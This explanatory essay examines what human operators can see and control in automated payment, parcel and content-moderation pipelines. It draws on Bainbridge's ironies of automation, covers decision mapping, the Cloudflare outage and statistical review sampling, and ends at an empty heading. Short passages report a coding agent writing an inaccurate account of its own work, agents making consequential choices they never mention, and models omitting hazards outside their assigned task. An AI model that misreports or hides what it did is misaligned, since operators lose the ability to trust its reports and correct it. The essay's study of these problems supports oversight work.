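# Infrastructural AI and what human operators can still see and control in large automated pipelines

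## Automated pipelines and what their operators can see

Infrastructural AI is artificial intelligence that works inside a system other activities depend on, such as a payment network, a parcel carrier or a large social platform. It acts routinely, and the people who use the system seldom notice it. The term has no settled technical definition. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), which argues for building more AI as infrastructure, describes a tool that "sits quietly inside existing tools and workflows" and returns outputs that users can inspect and verify. Payments, logistics and content moderation already use plenty of AI that works this quietly, but it is much less certain that anyone can inspect its outputs.

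Operators have the most reason to ask what humans can still see and control in an automated system. An operator is the person or team responsible for running a system from day to day, as distinct from its developers, customers and outside auditors. Operators usually run a pipeline, which is a chain of automated steps where each step's output is the next step's input.

### Three pipelines

When a shopper pays by card in an online shop, the shop sends a request to its acquirer, the firm that handles card payments for merchants. A fraud model may score the order at this point. For Visa's Cybersource service, the inputs include device identity, behaviour, location and account activity (Visa, 2025). Another model may help route the request, a function Visa offers acquirers in its authorisation product. The card network then adds its own risk score. According to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, this step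 uses more than 500 attributes per transaction and takes about a millisecond, though these are the vendor's figures for its own product. Visa's network shares the score with the issuer, the cardholder's bank, which uses it with its own rules and models to approve or decline the payment. Models at several firms may therefore contribute to the result the shopper sees.

At a parcel depot, a camera photographs each label, and if the barcode is damaged or the address is handwritten, a text-recognition model reads the address. Planning software forecasts the day's volume and assigns the parcel to a sorting lane and a lorry. A routing model may then order the driver's stops, and another model may predict the arrival time shown to the recipient. Staff handle the exceptions, such as labels that no system could read. If the model misreads a label with high confidence, the system doesn't flag it to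 staff, and the parcel goes onto the wrong lorry.

On a social platform, software typically compares a new post with digital fingerprints of files the platform has already banned. Classifiers then score the text, image or video against the platform's rules. The software removes the post if the score is above one threshold, leaves it up if the score is below another, and may queue it for a human reviewer if the score falls between the two. A ranking model separately decides how many people will see the post. That decision can matter as much as removal, and the author may be unable to tell a post that was ranked low from one that nobody found interesting.

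### Seeing, inferring, explaining and stepping in

Operational visibility is the operator's ability to know what the pipeline is doing, and to which cases, in time to act. A monthly report comes too late to provide this, and a chart of total declined card payments doesn't provide it if the operator can't find the cards affected.

What operators can see of an automated pipeline depends on the records it produces. Telemetry is the measurements a running system sends out about itself, such as rates, delays and error counts. An audit log stores individual events so that someone can later check what happened. Its value depends on integrity (nobody has changed the entries) and completeness (no event is missing). A trace links the records of one case across all the pipeline's steps.

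Control engineers call a system observable if someone who recorded its outputs for long enough could work out its internal state. In the simplest linear case, the state x is a list of n numbers that evolves as x(t+1) = A·x(t), and the instruments show y(t) = C·x(t). The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means successive readings contain n independent pieces of information about the starting state.

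Suppose a bank holds suspicious payments in two queues, and a display shows operators only the combined total. No new payments arrive. If half of the first queue and a tenth of the second clear every hour, and the total falls from 100 to 70 in an hour, each queue must have started with 50. If both queues clear at 30 per cent an hour, the total falls from 100 to 70 however the payments were split, so operators can't work out the split from the total, no matter how long they watch.

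Observability in this sense sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to be looking. Software engineers use the word more loosely, for the practice of combining telemetry, logs and traces, but the same limit applies. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that helps run online services, starts from a history of observations rather than the service's state itself, and its authors write that "reasoning cannot recover information that was never observed."

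Explainability is a separate property, the ability to give reasons for a model's output. An explanation tool is a method for producing such reasons, for instance a list of the inputs that weighed most, the smallest change that would have reversed the result, or a rationale in words. To intervene, a person needs an intervention point, a place in the pipeline where they can hold, change, stop or reverse an action. Rules and standards also distinguish these abilities. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats observability and transfer of control separately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the EU AI Act as listing monitoring for anomalies, interpreting outputs and overriding them among the things overseers should be able to do.

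An operator can have any of these without the others. For example, a fraud model at a card-issuing bank might start declining every payment at one supermarket chain on a Friday evening. If a database stores every input and score, an engineer could reconstruct the model's state exactly, but if the fraud desk has no display and nobody queries the database until Monday, the desk has only observability. If the desk instead has a live list of the affected cards, while a supplier holds the model's inputs and controls, it has only visibility. The staff know what is happening and to whom, but they can only make phone calls. If the desk has only an explanation tool, clerks can get sound reasons for any decline they look up, but they don't look any up because nothing shows them the surge. If the desk has only a switch that replaces the model with fixed rules, the staff have no information that would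 justify using it that evening.

### Four causes of lost visibility

Speed is the most obvious cause. A network that computes a score in a millisecond can compute a thousand in about the time a person needs to read the amount on one payment. Anyone who looks at a case therefore does so after the decision. Instead of judging individual cases, operators choose thresholds beforehand and study totals afterwards. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for tasks such as millisecond load balancing in power grids, where people are too slow to act, provided that the system's design and safeguards keep it safe. That seems right, but it shifts responsibility for safety to whoever designed the safeguards, probably without the operator present.

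Even if decisions were slower, there could still be too many to read. Operators who can open only some of the records need a signal that marks which ones to look at, and that signal usually comes from the pipeline itself or from another automated monitor. Unmarked cases go unread, so operators miss any problem that the marking misses. The number of quantities to track can also overwhelm people before the number of cases does. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that this happens in data centres, where power draw, temperature, network load and the placement of computing work interact under tight time limits, and people cannot reliably manage the combination in real time.

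The combined results of several models are harder to see than those of a single model because each team's dashboard covers only its own model. If three models run in sequence and each is right in 98 per cent of cases, with independent errors, each dashboard shows 98 per cent, but only 0.98³, or about 94 per cent, of cases come through all three steps correctly. No dashboard shows that figure unless someone links the records case by case. Operators can't safely calculate it from the separate figures either, because real errors are rarely independent, since a later model may receive inputs that an earlier one has distorted.

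Ordinary software has this problem too. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release keeps objects in memory without limit. As memory fills, the program stalls to clear space, which slows payment calls. The checkout software then retries those calls, and the extra traffic increases the delays until an alarm goes off. The alarm marks a symptom several steps from the cause. Restarting part of the service may reduce the delays for a while but leave the faulty release in place. Retries and queues can also make a downstream component look more abnormal than the one that caused the problem.

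The remaining cause is that another firm owns part of the pipeline. An issuer that receives a network's risk score can log the number and the time it arrived, but the network runs the computation and makes any changes to it. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), participants from critical infrastructure organisations reported limited visibility into upstream system changes and doubted how far contracts protected them.

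Operators may not be able to rely on a supplier's status display to locate a fault. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a 2017 workshop on software incidents, describes how a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test software became unresponsive. The engineers deleted stale machines, killed and restarted the running ones and raised a quota, but the problem returned. Eventually they suspected a message queue that another company hosted for them. The console showed the queue as healthy, and the supplier assured them that the fault lay elsewhere. They moved to a new queue anyway, using a fallback method because their usual tool for such changes was the service that had failed. The system recovered after the move. The supplier never provided any information that helped them diagnose the problem.

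### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this was clear before today's pipelines existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks. She argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rest. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants must therefore rely on an alarm, and someone must then notice when the alarm breaks. Plants traditionally made operators write a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

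Bainbridge's more serious argument applies even to an alert monitor. Where engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more dimensions and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly. The monitor can only judge at some higher level whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has no sound basis for preferring that judgement when the two disagree, which is why Bainbridge called the task impossible.

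It is fair to call checking individual decisions as they happen impossible, but operators can still check some results later. A bank learns about much of the fraud it let through because cardholders complain. It learns far less about the honest payments it refused, since a payment that never took place has no outcome to examine. An operator who relies on later checks will therefore tend to know more about one kind of error than the other.

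Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the reading steady until it can no longer compensate, and by then the trend is beyond control. This is one form of silent failure, in which a faulty system keeps running and its usual indicators stay normal. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She added that if operators had to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if this made it less efficient. A moderation team could perhaps accept this for difficult posts, but a card network that slowed to reading speed would be useless to shops.

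Operators who take over suddenly have had no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Manual skill also fades without practice. Great Circle, a consultancy that sells help with incidents, makes the same point about engineers who run online services. Its example is software that adds servers as traffic grows. One day it starts so many that they overwhelm the database with connection requests, time out and try again in a loop. The engineers must then reason about scaling, which has not been part of their daily work since the software took it over. The consultancy offers no measurements, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed case studies from three technology-dependent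 domains to see where her ironies persisted.

### Operators see only representations

Bainbridge reported a suggestion that plants should keep directly wired displays for the most important readings and use computer-generated ones for detail. A software pipeline has no equivalent of a directly wired display. David Woods and colleagues at Ohio State University, working with engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX, made this lack the framework of the STELLA report.

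The report divides a computer system with a "line of representation," which consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. The programs and machines are below the line, and the people who build, watch and repair them are above it. Nobody sees or touches anything below the line directly. An engineer sees a chart or a row of text and uses a mental model of the system to infer what must be going on underneath. The engineer also uses this model to predict the effect of typing a command. Each person's model differs a little from a colleague's, and all of them are incomplete and become outdated as the system changes.

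One of the workshop's cases shows how a stale model does damage. To build a single test server, a team changed an installation recipe to fetch the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. They believed that installing one server could not affect the others. But a routine update process, which ran every ten minutes, began applying the new recipe to several hundred servers, where the new Apache failed to start. Some of the team's monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the team lost part of its view of the failing servers. The site kept running on a few servers whose update process happened to be broken.

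In another case, a program recorded every typed command, partly to create an audit trail. When the logging system behind it stalled, the program made those commands hang. The instruments are also software below the line, so they can fail along with the rest of the system or make the failure worse. The workshop covered only three incidents, one chosen by each company, and staff had contained all three, so the report cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

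All instruments, including altimeters, stand between people and machines, but people can check some of them without relying on another instrument. A depot supervisor who doubts the screen can walk over to the lorry and look at the parcels, but a social platform's moderator can only check a dashboard by opening another display.

### When the automated part is a learned model or an agent

The computer Bainbridge described followed written rules, but too fast for its operator to check. A learned model gets its behaviour from data. Mastercard, for example, is training a model on billions of anonymised transactions and plans to go on to hundreds of billions. There is no written rule for the correct score for a given payment, so an operator could not check the score against one even with unlimited time. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour while every step in the pipeline diagram stays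 the same. According to TechInformed, Mastercard expects to use this one model across several product lines, whereas its earlier tools had narrower jobs, so a change in the model may affect several product lines.

A model's instructions can also narrow what it reports. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out hazards they could otherwise have reported, because their assigned task was about something else. It presents this as a new irony to add to Bainbridge's, because people automate perception to catch hazards, but the assigned task makes the automation omit unexpected ones, and the people who trust it are poorly placed to notice.

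An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own sequence of actions and carries them out with software tools. Developers cannot list all the possible sequences in advance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so testing before release cannot cover them all. An agent may also use models in several roles, such as planner, executor and evaluator, and the exchanges between them can obscure important information before a person sees any output.

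A more basic change is that an agent writes an account of its own work, which operators read, while an instrument such as a temperature gauge can be wrong but only gives a measurement. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded session in which a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that some authentication setup was missing, although it had already inspected the source file that contained it. Anyone who read only the report would have believed something false about the code, even though the evidence against it was earlier in the same record.

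Choices that the agent never mentions are even harder to catch. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test around such choices in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* In one part, they took working, documented software and made five changes to each program's behaviour, 500 in all. A change might replace a scoring rule that required an exact match with one that accepted a similar meaning. Each changed program had to pass its existing tests but fail a new test written to expose the change. These silent failures show that software can pass all its existing tests and still no longer do what its documentation describes.

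Sun and colleagues then asked eight language models to find such consequential choices, first from the raw records and then with evidence from the same records sorted into a graph of linked behaviours. The graph helped in most settings, so part of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence, which is scattered across messages, tool results and files. The tests cover only software engineering, and their results may not carry over to payments or parcels.

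Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about the human overseer. They argue that agents keep asking for permission, that users tire and stop reading what they approve, and that long use of automation erodes the abilities oversight needs. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about writing essays or code. It gives good reason to expect the same effect in a fraud team or a dispatch office, but does not measure it there.

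### How far AI acts without approval

AI has begun to do some of the operator's work. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 published systems that use language models to help run online services by grouping alarms, finding the causes of faults, proposing repairs, or making them. They classified each system by the strongest action it took in testing without a new human decision, and ignored what its designers hoped it would do later.

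| Level of authority | What the system does without a new human decision | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Offline analytic | Scores or ranks the data it receives | 0 |
| Copilot | Retrieves, summarises and recommends | 14 |
| Read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries, changes nothing | 6 |
| Supervised operator | Prepares an action, or executes one that a person has explicitly approved | 0 |
| Bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and executes reversible actions that people approved in advance | 2 |

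Both systems in the last row work within tight limits. Nissist carries out repairs that its predefined tools support and hands the rest to engineers; its evaluation was a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own changes, and its developers tested it on interactive benchmarks. Neither has results from a controlled comparison in live operation. According to the survey, the only system in the wider literature that does is Narya, an older design without a language model. Narya predicts failures and takes preventive measures from a small fixed set, and its developers followed the results for fifteen months.

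The survey covers work published up to August 2026, so companies may have gone further in private. Its small numbers also concern only the authority to change a running service. Within the pipelines themselves, automatic decisions without case-by-case approval have long been common. According to Visa, more than 8,000 financial institutions in 129 countries were using its risk scoring, which takes milliseconds, by 2019.

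## Mapping where a pipeline makes its decisions

Before operators can watch automatic decisions or step in, they need to know where the pipeline makes them. A decision map lists every point where a different output would have changed what happened to a case. Ordinary architecture diagrams show which program sends data to which, but not which of those messages affect someone's payment, parcel or post.

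The map should include steps that few people would think of as decisions, such as the confidence level above which a parcel depot's software accepts its own reading of a label without asking a clerk. It should also include defaults. *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide from the payments company Stripe for its merchants, includes a sample record of a payment that went through even though its fraud check failed because of an error. Another entry should cover what happens when a party doesn't answer within the payment's time limit.

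### What each entry records

Each entry has six fields. The example below fills them in for one decision, in which Stripe's fraud software, Radar, blocks a suspicious card payment before it reaches the card network.

| Field | What the merchant would write |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Hundreds of risk factors, drawn from this payment and from Stripe's other merchants |
| Model or rule version | The merchant's threshold or risk setting on that date, and Stripe's model version if Stripe supplies it |
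| Owner | Stripe for the model, a named employee for the setting |
| Downstream users | Order handling, the manual review queue, monthly fraud reports |
| Reversibility | None for this attempt: putting the customer on an allow list affects only later attempts |
| Intervention point | The risk setting, the merchant's own rules and the allow list |

The version field can be hard to fill in. By default, Radar treats a score of 75 or more out of 99 as high risk and blocks the payment, but under the newer scheme in Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, the software manages the threshold automatically, so writing "75" may not be enough. Changing the risk setting also alters several separate controls and their thresholds, according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*. Some of these controls use different models from the one that produces the score on the merchant's screen, so that score may not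 be what triggered the block.

The owner field may need several names. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that organisations must assign oversight explicitly, because it doesn't arise by itself. They distinguish between people who correct single outputs as they appear, those who watch totals and retrain the system, and those who enforce legal and contractual duties. They also treat monitoring and intervening as separate flows of information. A map therefore needs to record who can see a decision separately from who can change it, since these may be different people or even different companies.

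### A card payment, party by party

Five parties handle an online card payment: the merchant, the payment gateway that takes the card details from the merchant, the acquirer, the card network and the issuer. One company may do more than one of these jobs.

The gateway may make a fraud decision before it sends the request to the network. According to Stripe's *Risk insights*, merchants on certain Stripe plans can see the resulting score and look up the risk factors behind it for up to six months. If Stripe blocks the payment, it marks the record as not sent to the network. The issuer therefore never learns that its customer tried to pay, and its own count of refusals omits the attempt.

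If the payment goes ahead, the network adds its own score. Visa bases its score on up to two years of account history. Marqeta, which runs software for card issuers, returns the network's score to its clients as a whole number from 0 to 99. Marqeta's documentation describes this number as generated by its own RiskControl product, but also as identical to the score from Visa or Mastercard. An issuer that used the product name to fill in the owner field would enter the wrong company.

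The network may also make the decision itself. Visa offers issuers a tool that applies the issuers' own rules and can decline a payment during authorisation. The *Debit Card Event Notification File*, a specification from the banking platform Helix, has a code that distinguishes requests Helix approved or denied from those the network provider decided and reported to Helix afterwards. Without such a code, an issuer's staff might search their own systems for the cause of a decision that another company made.

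Issuers can also lack information that exists elsewhere in the chain. CardinalCommerce's *A U.S. Issuer's Experience with Visa's IDX Solution* describes a bank that couldn't see relevant data from the shopper's identity check when it authorised payments, so it was more likely to decline them. The document is marketing for the product that filled the gap, but the gap is plausible because the identity check and the authorisation are separate steps.

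The issuer's answer returns by the same path, with much less detail than the issuer had. Stripe's *Card declines* says that issuers' automated systems consider spending habits, the account balance and card data, but issuers classify most declines as generic and discuss the specifics only with the cardholder. The network supplies a code of two to four characters whose meaning depends on the card brand. Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees* shows how Visa groups these codes, for instance by whether the issuer will never approve the payment or just can't approve it now. The grouping helps a merchant decide whether to try again, but it doesn't show what the issuer's fraud model flagged.

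Even the source of a refusal can be unclear. In Stripe's list of decline codes, "generic_decline" covers both a refusal for an unknown reason and a block by Stripe's own software. A merchant who exports only that column cannot tell the two apart. A separate outcome field distinguishes the types of failure, but staff have to know to read it. Shoppers learn even less, because Stripe tells merchants to present suspected fraud as a generic decline.

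| Party | What it can decide | What it usually sees | Where its sight ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Its own rules, and whether to ship | The gateway's score on some plans, the type of failure, a decline code | The network's score and the issuer's reasons |
| Gateway | Whether to block before sending | Its own score and inputs, the returned codes | The issuer's models and account data |
| Acquirer | How to route the request | The request and the response code | The issuer's reasons |
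| Card network | Some declines, under issuers' rules | Its own score and inputs, the response | The issuer's internal models, and payments blocked earlier |
| Issuer | Whether to approve | The network's score, its own models, the account | How the network computed the score, and payments blocked earlier |

Individual contracts change this arrangement. For example, a merchant can get a Mastercard fraud score for online payments, as *Mastercard Expert Monitoring Solutions Processing* explains. The five parties may also share suppliers. *Radar fraud scores for Issuing authorizations* describes fraud scores that Stripe offers to card issuers, and Stripe's software may already have scored the same payment for the shop. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* describes how issuers can use Mastercard's model for payments on other networks. Two fraud checks on a map may therefore come from one supplier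 and make similar mistakes, which is a good reason to name the supplier in the owner field even when a bank or merchant runs the software.

### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

Even a firm that owned the whole pipeline would struggle to complete the map. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, explains why. Compilers and similar tools can trace which pieces of code depend on each other, but few tools at the time did the same for data, so engineers could easily build long chains of data dependencies that were hard to untangle later.

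One cause is entanglement. A model learns how much weight to give each input alongside all the others, so changing one input can alter the importance of the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The danger is greatest when another team or company controls the input and can update it at any time. Even a correction can do damage, because the receiving model has probably adapted to the old error.

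Suppose an issuer declines every payment with a network score of 80 or more. Out of 100,000 payments, 1,000 score at least 80 and another 600 score between 75 and 79. The network then recalibrates its model, and every score rises by five points. The issuer now declines 1,600 payments instead of 1,000, although its staff have changed nothing and the payments are no riskier. A pipeline map that included the network's model version would at least give the staff a possible cause to check.

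Changes of this kind do reach other firms. In a Visa case study, a technical lead at the payments company Adyen recalls a clear jump in approval rates when an update to a risk score took effect. The jump was welcome, and Visa published the story to promote its product, but a harmful change could reach other firms the same way.

An entry can also omit undeclared consumers of a model's output. A team writes its model's scores to a log or a shared table, and another team, short of time, starts using them as an input. The first team doesn't know, so it can't warn the second before changing the model. At a social platform, for example, the advertising team might use a moderation classifier's score to decide which posts can carry adverts. Making the classifier stricter would then reduce some authors' income even if no posts were removed. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access so that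 anyone who uses an output has to identify themselves.

Old inputs can remain in use after everyone has forgotten them. In an example from the same paper, a company changes its product numbering but leaves both the old and the new numbers in its model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products and starts making errors.

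Feedback loops are even harder to draw, because part of the loop runs outside the software. A model can influence its own future training data, as a fraud model does with every payment it blocks. Sculley and colleagues suggest some randomisation as a partial remedy. Stripe alters the reported risk score for a small subset of payments, partly to measure its models and gather data for new ones. This probably improves the models, but it also means that the score a merchant records isn't always the one the model produced.

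In a hidden feedback loop, two systems with no direct connection influence each other through the world. Card retries can create one. When a payment is declined, the merchant's software tries again. The issuer's systems may treat the repeated attempts as a sign of fraud and decline more legitimate payments. Neither the merchant nor the issuer could find the loop by inspecting its own software. Stripe warns merchants about this problem and recommends no more than eight retries.

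### How far along the supply chain anyone can see

A pipeline is harder to map when other companies supply its models. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but may know nothing about the connections beyond those. A firm that rents out a model may not know what its customers use it for, and those customers seldom know how the firm trained and tested it.

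Cobbe and colleagues also note that the chain can differ from case to case. Their example is a video system that detects a face, sends it to a separate recognition service and then, depending on the result, sends a record to a third system. A video without a face would follow a shorter path. Because the full set of companies involved may become clear only after the system has produced its output, a map based on contracts or one typical case can miss suppliers that handle only unusual cases.

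A company that builds a service on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the end user doesn't see. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but can see only that one. A platform that rents a language model to judge posts could therefore record its own moderation instructions in full and still lack part of what the model received.

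Suppliers may also withhold what they know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this mainly to commercial confidentiality, and adds that a supplier may not know about a risk it has created. Some risks arise from combining several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the final user puts the system into use, so even an honestly answered supplier questionnaire would not reveal them in advance.

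Public information is enough for only a partial map. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 providers of large models and used automated searches and a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations. Their map can show which companies many others depend on, but it omits private deals and is most detailed around the large model providers. A bank could use it to learn about a well-known AI company's suppliers, but probably not to learn which model a small fraud vendor's product uses.

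Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong basis for regulating such chains, because often no company knows enough about both how a model was made and how others use it. Operators need to know less than that, and can record that an input comes from outside, whom to call about it, and what the pipeline does if it is late, missing or wrong. They should also mark where their knowledge stops, because a map that ends at the last known supplier looks complete.

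### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

A dependency left off the map can do serious damage even when one company owns both ends of it. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and websites can use the score to block bots. The model reads a file listing its features, the traits it uses for the prediction. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems quickly copied it across the network so that the model could keep up with new attacks.

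According to Cloudflare's (2025) report, published on the day of the outage, engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see details of underlying tables that they could already access. But the query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns without specifying the database, so it now returned duplicates from the underlying tables. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the new file past the software's limit of 200. This crashed the newer version of the program that routes traffic, and from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw error pages.

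An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but finding the cause took about two more hours. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so the file, which was rebuilt every five minutes, could come out good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, which was very unusual for an internal error. This made engineers suspect an attack, and they were already worried about a recent series of very large ones. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, which strengthened their suspicion.

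The first visible symptom was also misleading. Workers KV, a storage service, performed badly because it relied on the failing traffic software, and the team tried to restore it by managing traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot-detection file was the trigger. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good file in place worldwide by 14:30, when most traffic recovered. The remaining services returned to normal by 17:06.

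ThousandEyes (2025), a service that measures internet performance from outside, recorded server errors rather than connection failures. Such evidence can direct a search towards the servers' software, but it can't identify the file.

The inputs field in the bot score's entry would have shown the dependency on the database query if whoever filled it in had traced the feature file back that far. It would have been easy to stop at the feature file. The map also needed to include the file's downstream users, namely the traffic-routing program on every machine, with its limit of 200 features. That would have shown that a fault in bot detection could stop traffic altogether. The engineers changing the permissions wouldn't have foreseen the duplicates from the map, but they would have had a reason to check the query. Later, the team could have compared the on-and-off failures with a list of the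 files that Cloudflare rebuilt every few minutes.

Two further effects belong on such a map. The bad file that caused the crash didn't crash the older version of the routing program. That version instead gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots by score would have turned away many real visitors. This is the kind of silent failure Bainbridge feared. Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. The map should therefore list what each intervention point depends on.

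### Testing the map against the pipeline

Operators can check a map by choosing real cases at random and following each from arrival to final result. At every step, they compare the map's entry with the inputs the step used, the version that ran and who received the output. This requires a trace of each case, usually built on a shared identifier. The cases must come from everything that entered the pipeline, because a sample of completed payments would leave out those that an early step blocked. Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules* similarly warns that when issuers test a new rule on past payments, the results may exclude payments that other layers of defence had already stopped.

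Checking a small sample of cases against the map usually reveals common gaps but misses rare ones. If a share p of cases takes a route that isn't on the map, the chance that n random cases include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 cases, operators have an 87 per cent chance of finding a route that 2 per cent of cases take, but less than a 10 per cent chance if only one case in a thousand takes it. Reaching 95 per cent for the rarer route would take about 3,000 cases, so it makes sense to add cases from groups likely to take unusual routes, such as refunds, damaged labels or successful appeals. The trail may end in a code where a case passes to another company, and the map should record that too.

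Following cases shows the routes they took, but not how a change to the pipeline would affect them. To find out, operators can change one component in a test environment, run the same cases before and after, and compare every output they can collect. They might raise an incoming fraud score by five points, remove an input or replace a model with its next version. If an output changes without a matching entry in the map, the map is missing a dependency. At Cloudflare, applying the new permissions to a test copy of the database and comparing the feature files before and after would have exposed the duplicate rows, provided the copy had the same underlying tables and the test included the query. A test that checked only whether database users could still log in would have missed them.

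Test environments often replace other companies' systems with simple stand-ins, which can't reproduce an issuer's reaction to repeated payment attempts. They also won't reveal undeclared programs that read the live logs. To find those, operators can require every program that reads an output to identify itself, then investigate any that isn't on the map.

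## Working out how many decisions people can check

Once operators have mapped the pipeline's decisions, they can estimate how many a person could realistically check. Content moderation is a useful example because EU law requires large platforms to publish how often they act. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) studied 1.58 billion moderation actions that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported from March to October 2024. These actions include removing a post, limiting who can see it and suspending an account.

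### The cost of checking everything

Those eight months had 245 days, so the platforms reported about 6.4 million actions a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take about 54,000 hours a day, or about 7,700 reviewers working seven hours each with no days off. The 30 seconds is only an illustration, since a short comment may take five seconds and a long video or a joke in dialect may take many minutes. The total number of actions is also uncertain. The counts that Tessa and colleagues list for each platform add up to about 1.33 billion, which would require about 6,500 reviewers.

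In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million actions from the same eight platforms for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day, or enough work for 4,100 people. The platforms' own reports for the same half-year list about 794 million actions taken on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, more than the EU's database holds for all kinds of action combined. The database count therefore doesn't show that the platforms moderated less than in 2024.

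TikTok's figures vary widely depending on what the company counts. For that half-year, the database lists 169 million of these own-initiative actions by TikTok, while TikTok's report lists 259 million. TikTok's headline figure was about 112 million removals, which included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. For the previous half-year, TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million.

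Checking only the removals may be feasible. The trade publication Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026 and had 3,738 moderators there. If each check took 30 seconds, about 680 people could check every removal. The moderators also have other work, such as handling user reports and appeals.

But removals are a small part of what the pipeline decides. TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5 per cent of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads, or 380 million a day, that TikTok either removed or left up. Checking them all at the same speed would take about 450,000 people.

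Platforms are meanwhile giving people less of this work. Software made 94.1 per cent of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. The number of TikTok moderators for the EU has fallen by about 40 per cent from the 6,354 reported in October 2024, despite a rise of 64 in the latest half-year. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move to more advanced AI models over the next few years. It expects to need less human review where automation is easy, and to keep its experts for the most sensitive and difficult cases.

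### What a random sample can establish

Since people can't check everything, operators check a random sample, as they do when testing a pipeline map. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when n·p is about 3, so reviewers who find no errors can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

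By this rule, if people check 3,000 actions and find no errors, the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. At 30 seconds each, the checks take 25 hours, which four people can manage in a day. The number of actions in the pipeline hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample and every action is equally likely to be selected.

An error rate of 0.1 per cent could still mean 6,400 wrong actions a day across the eight platforms. Samples of moderation decisions are also likely to contain mistakes. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, which implies that about one removal in ten was a mistake.

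When reviewers find mistakes, they can estimate the error rate with a margin of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate they found and n is the number of decisions they checked. For a 10 per cent error rate and 3,000 checks, the margin is about 1.1 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many checks.

Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. Here it divided the same mistakes by all posts instead of by removals, which makes the rate sound much better. But Meta counts its posts in hundreds of billions a quarter, and 0.1 per cent of every 100 billion is 100 million. The figure of one in ten is more informative for a user whose post has disappeared, because it is the share of removals that were mistakes.

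### Rare errors and small groups

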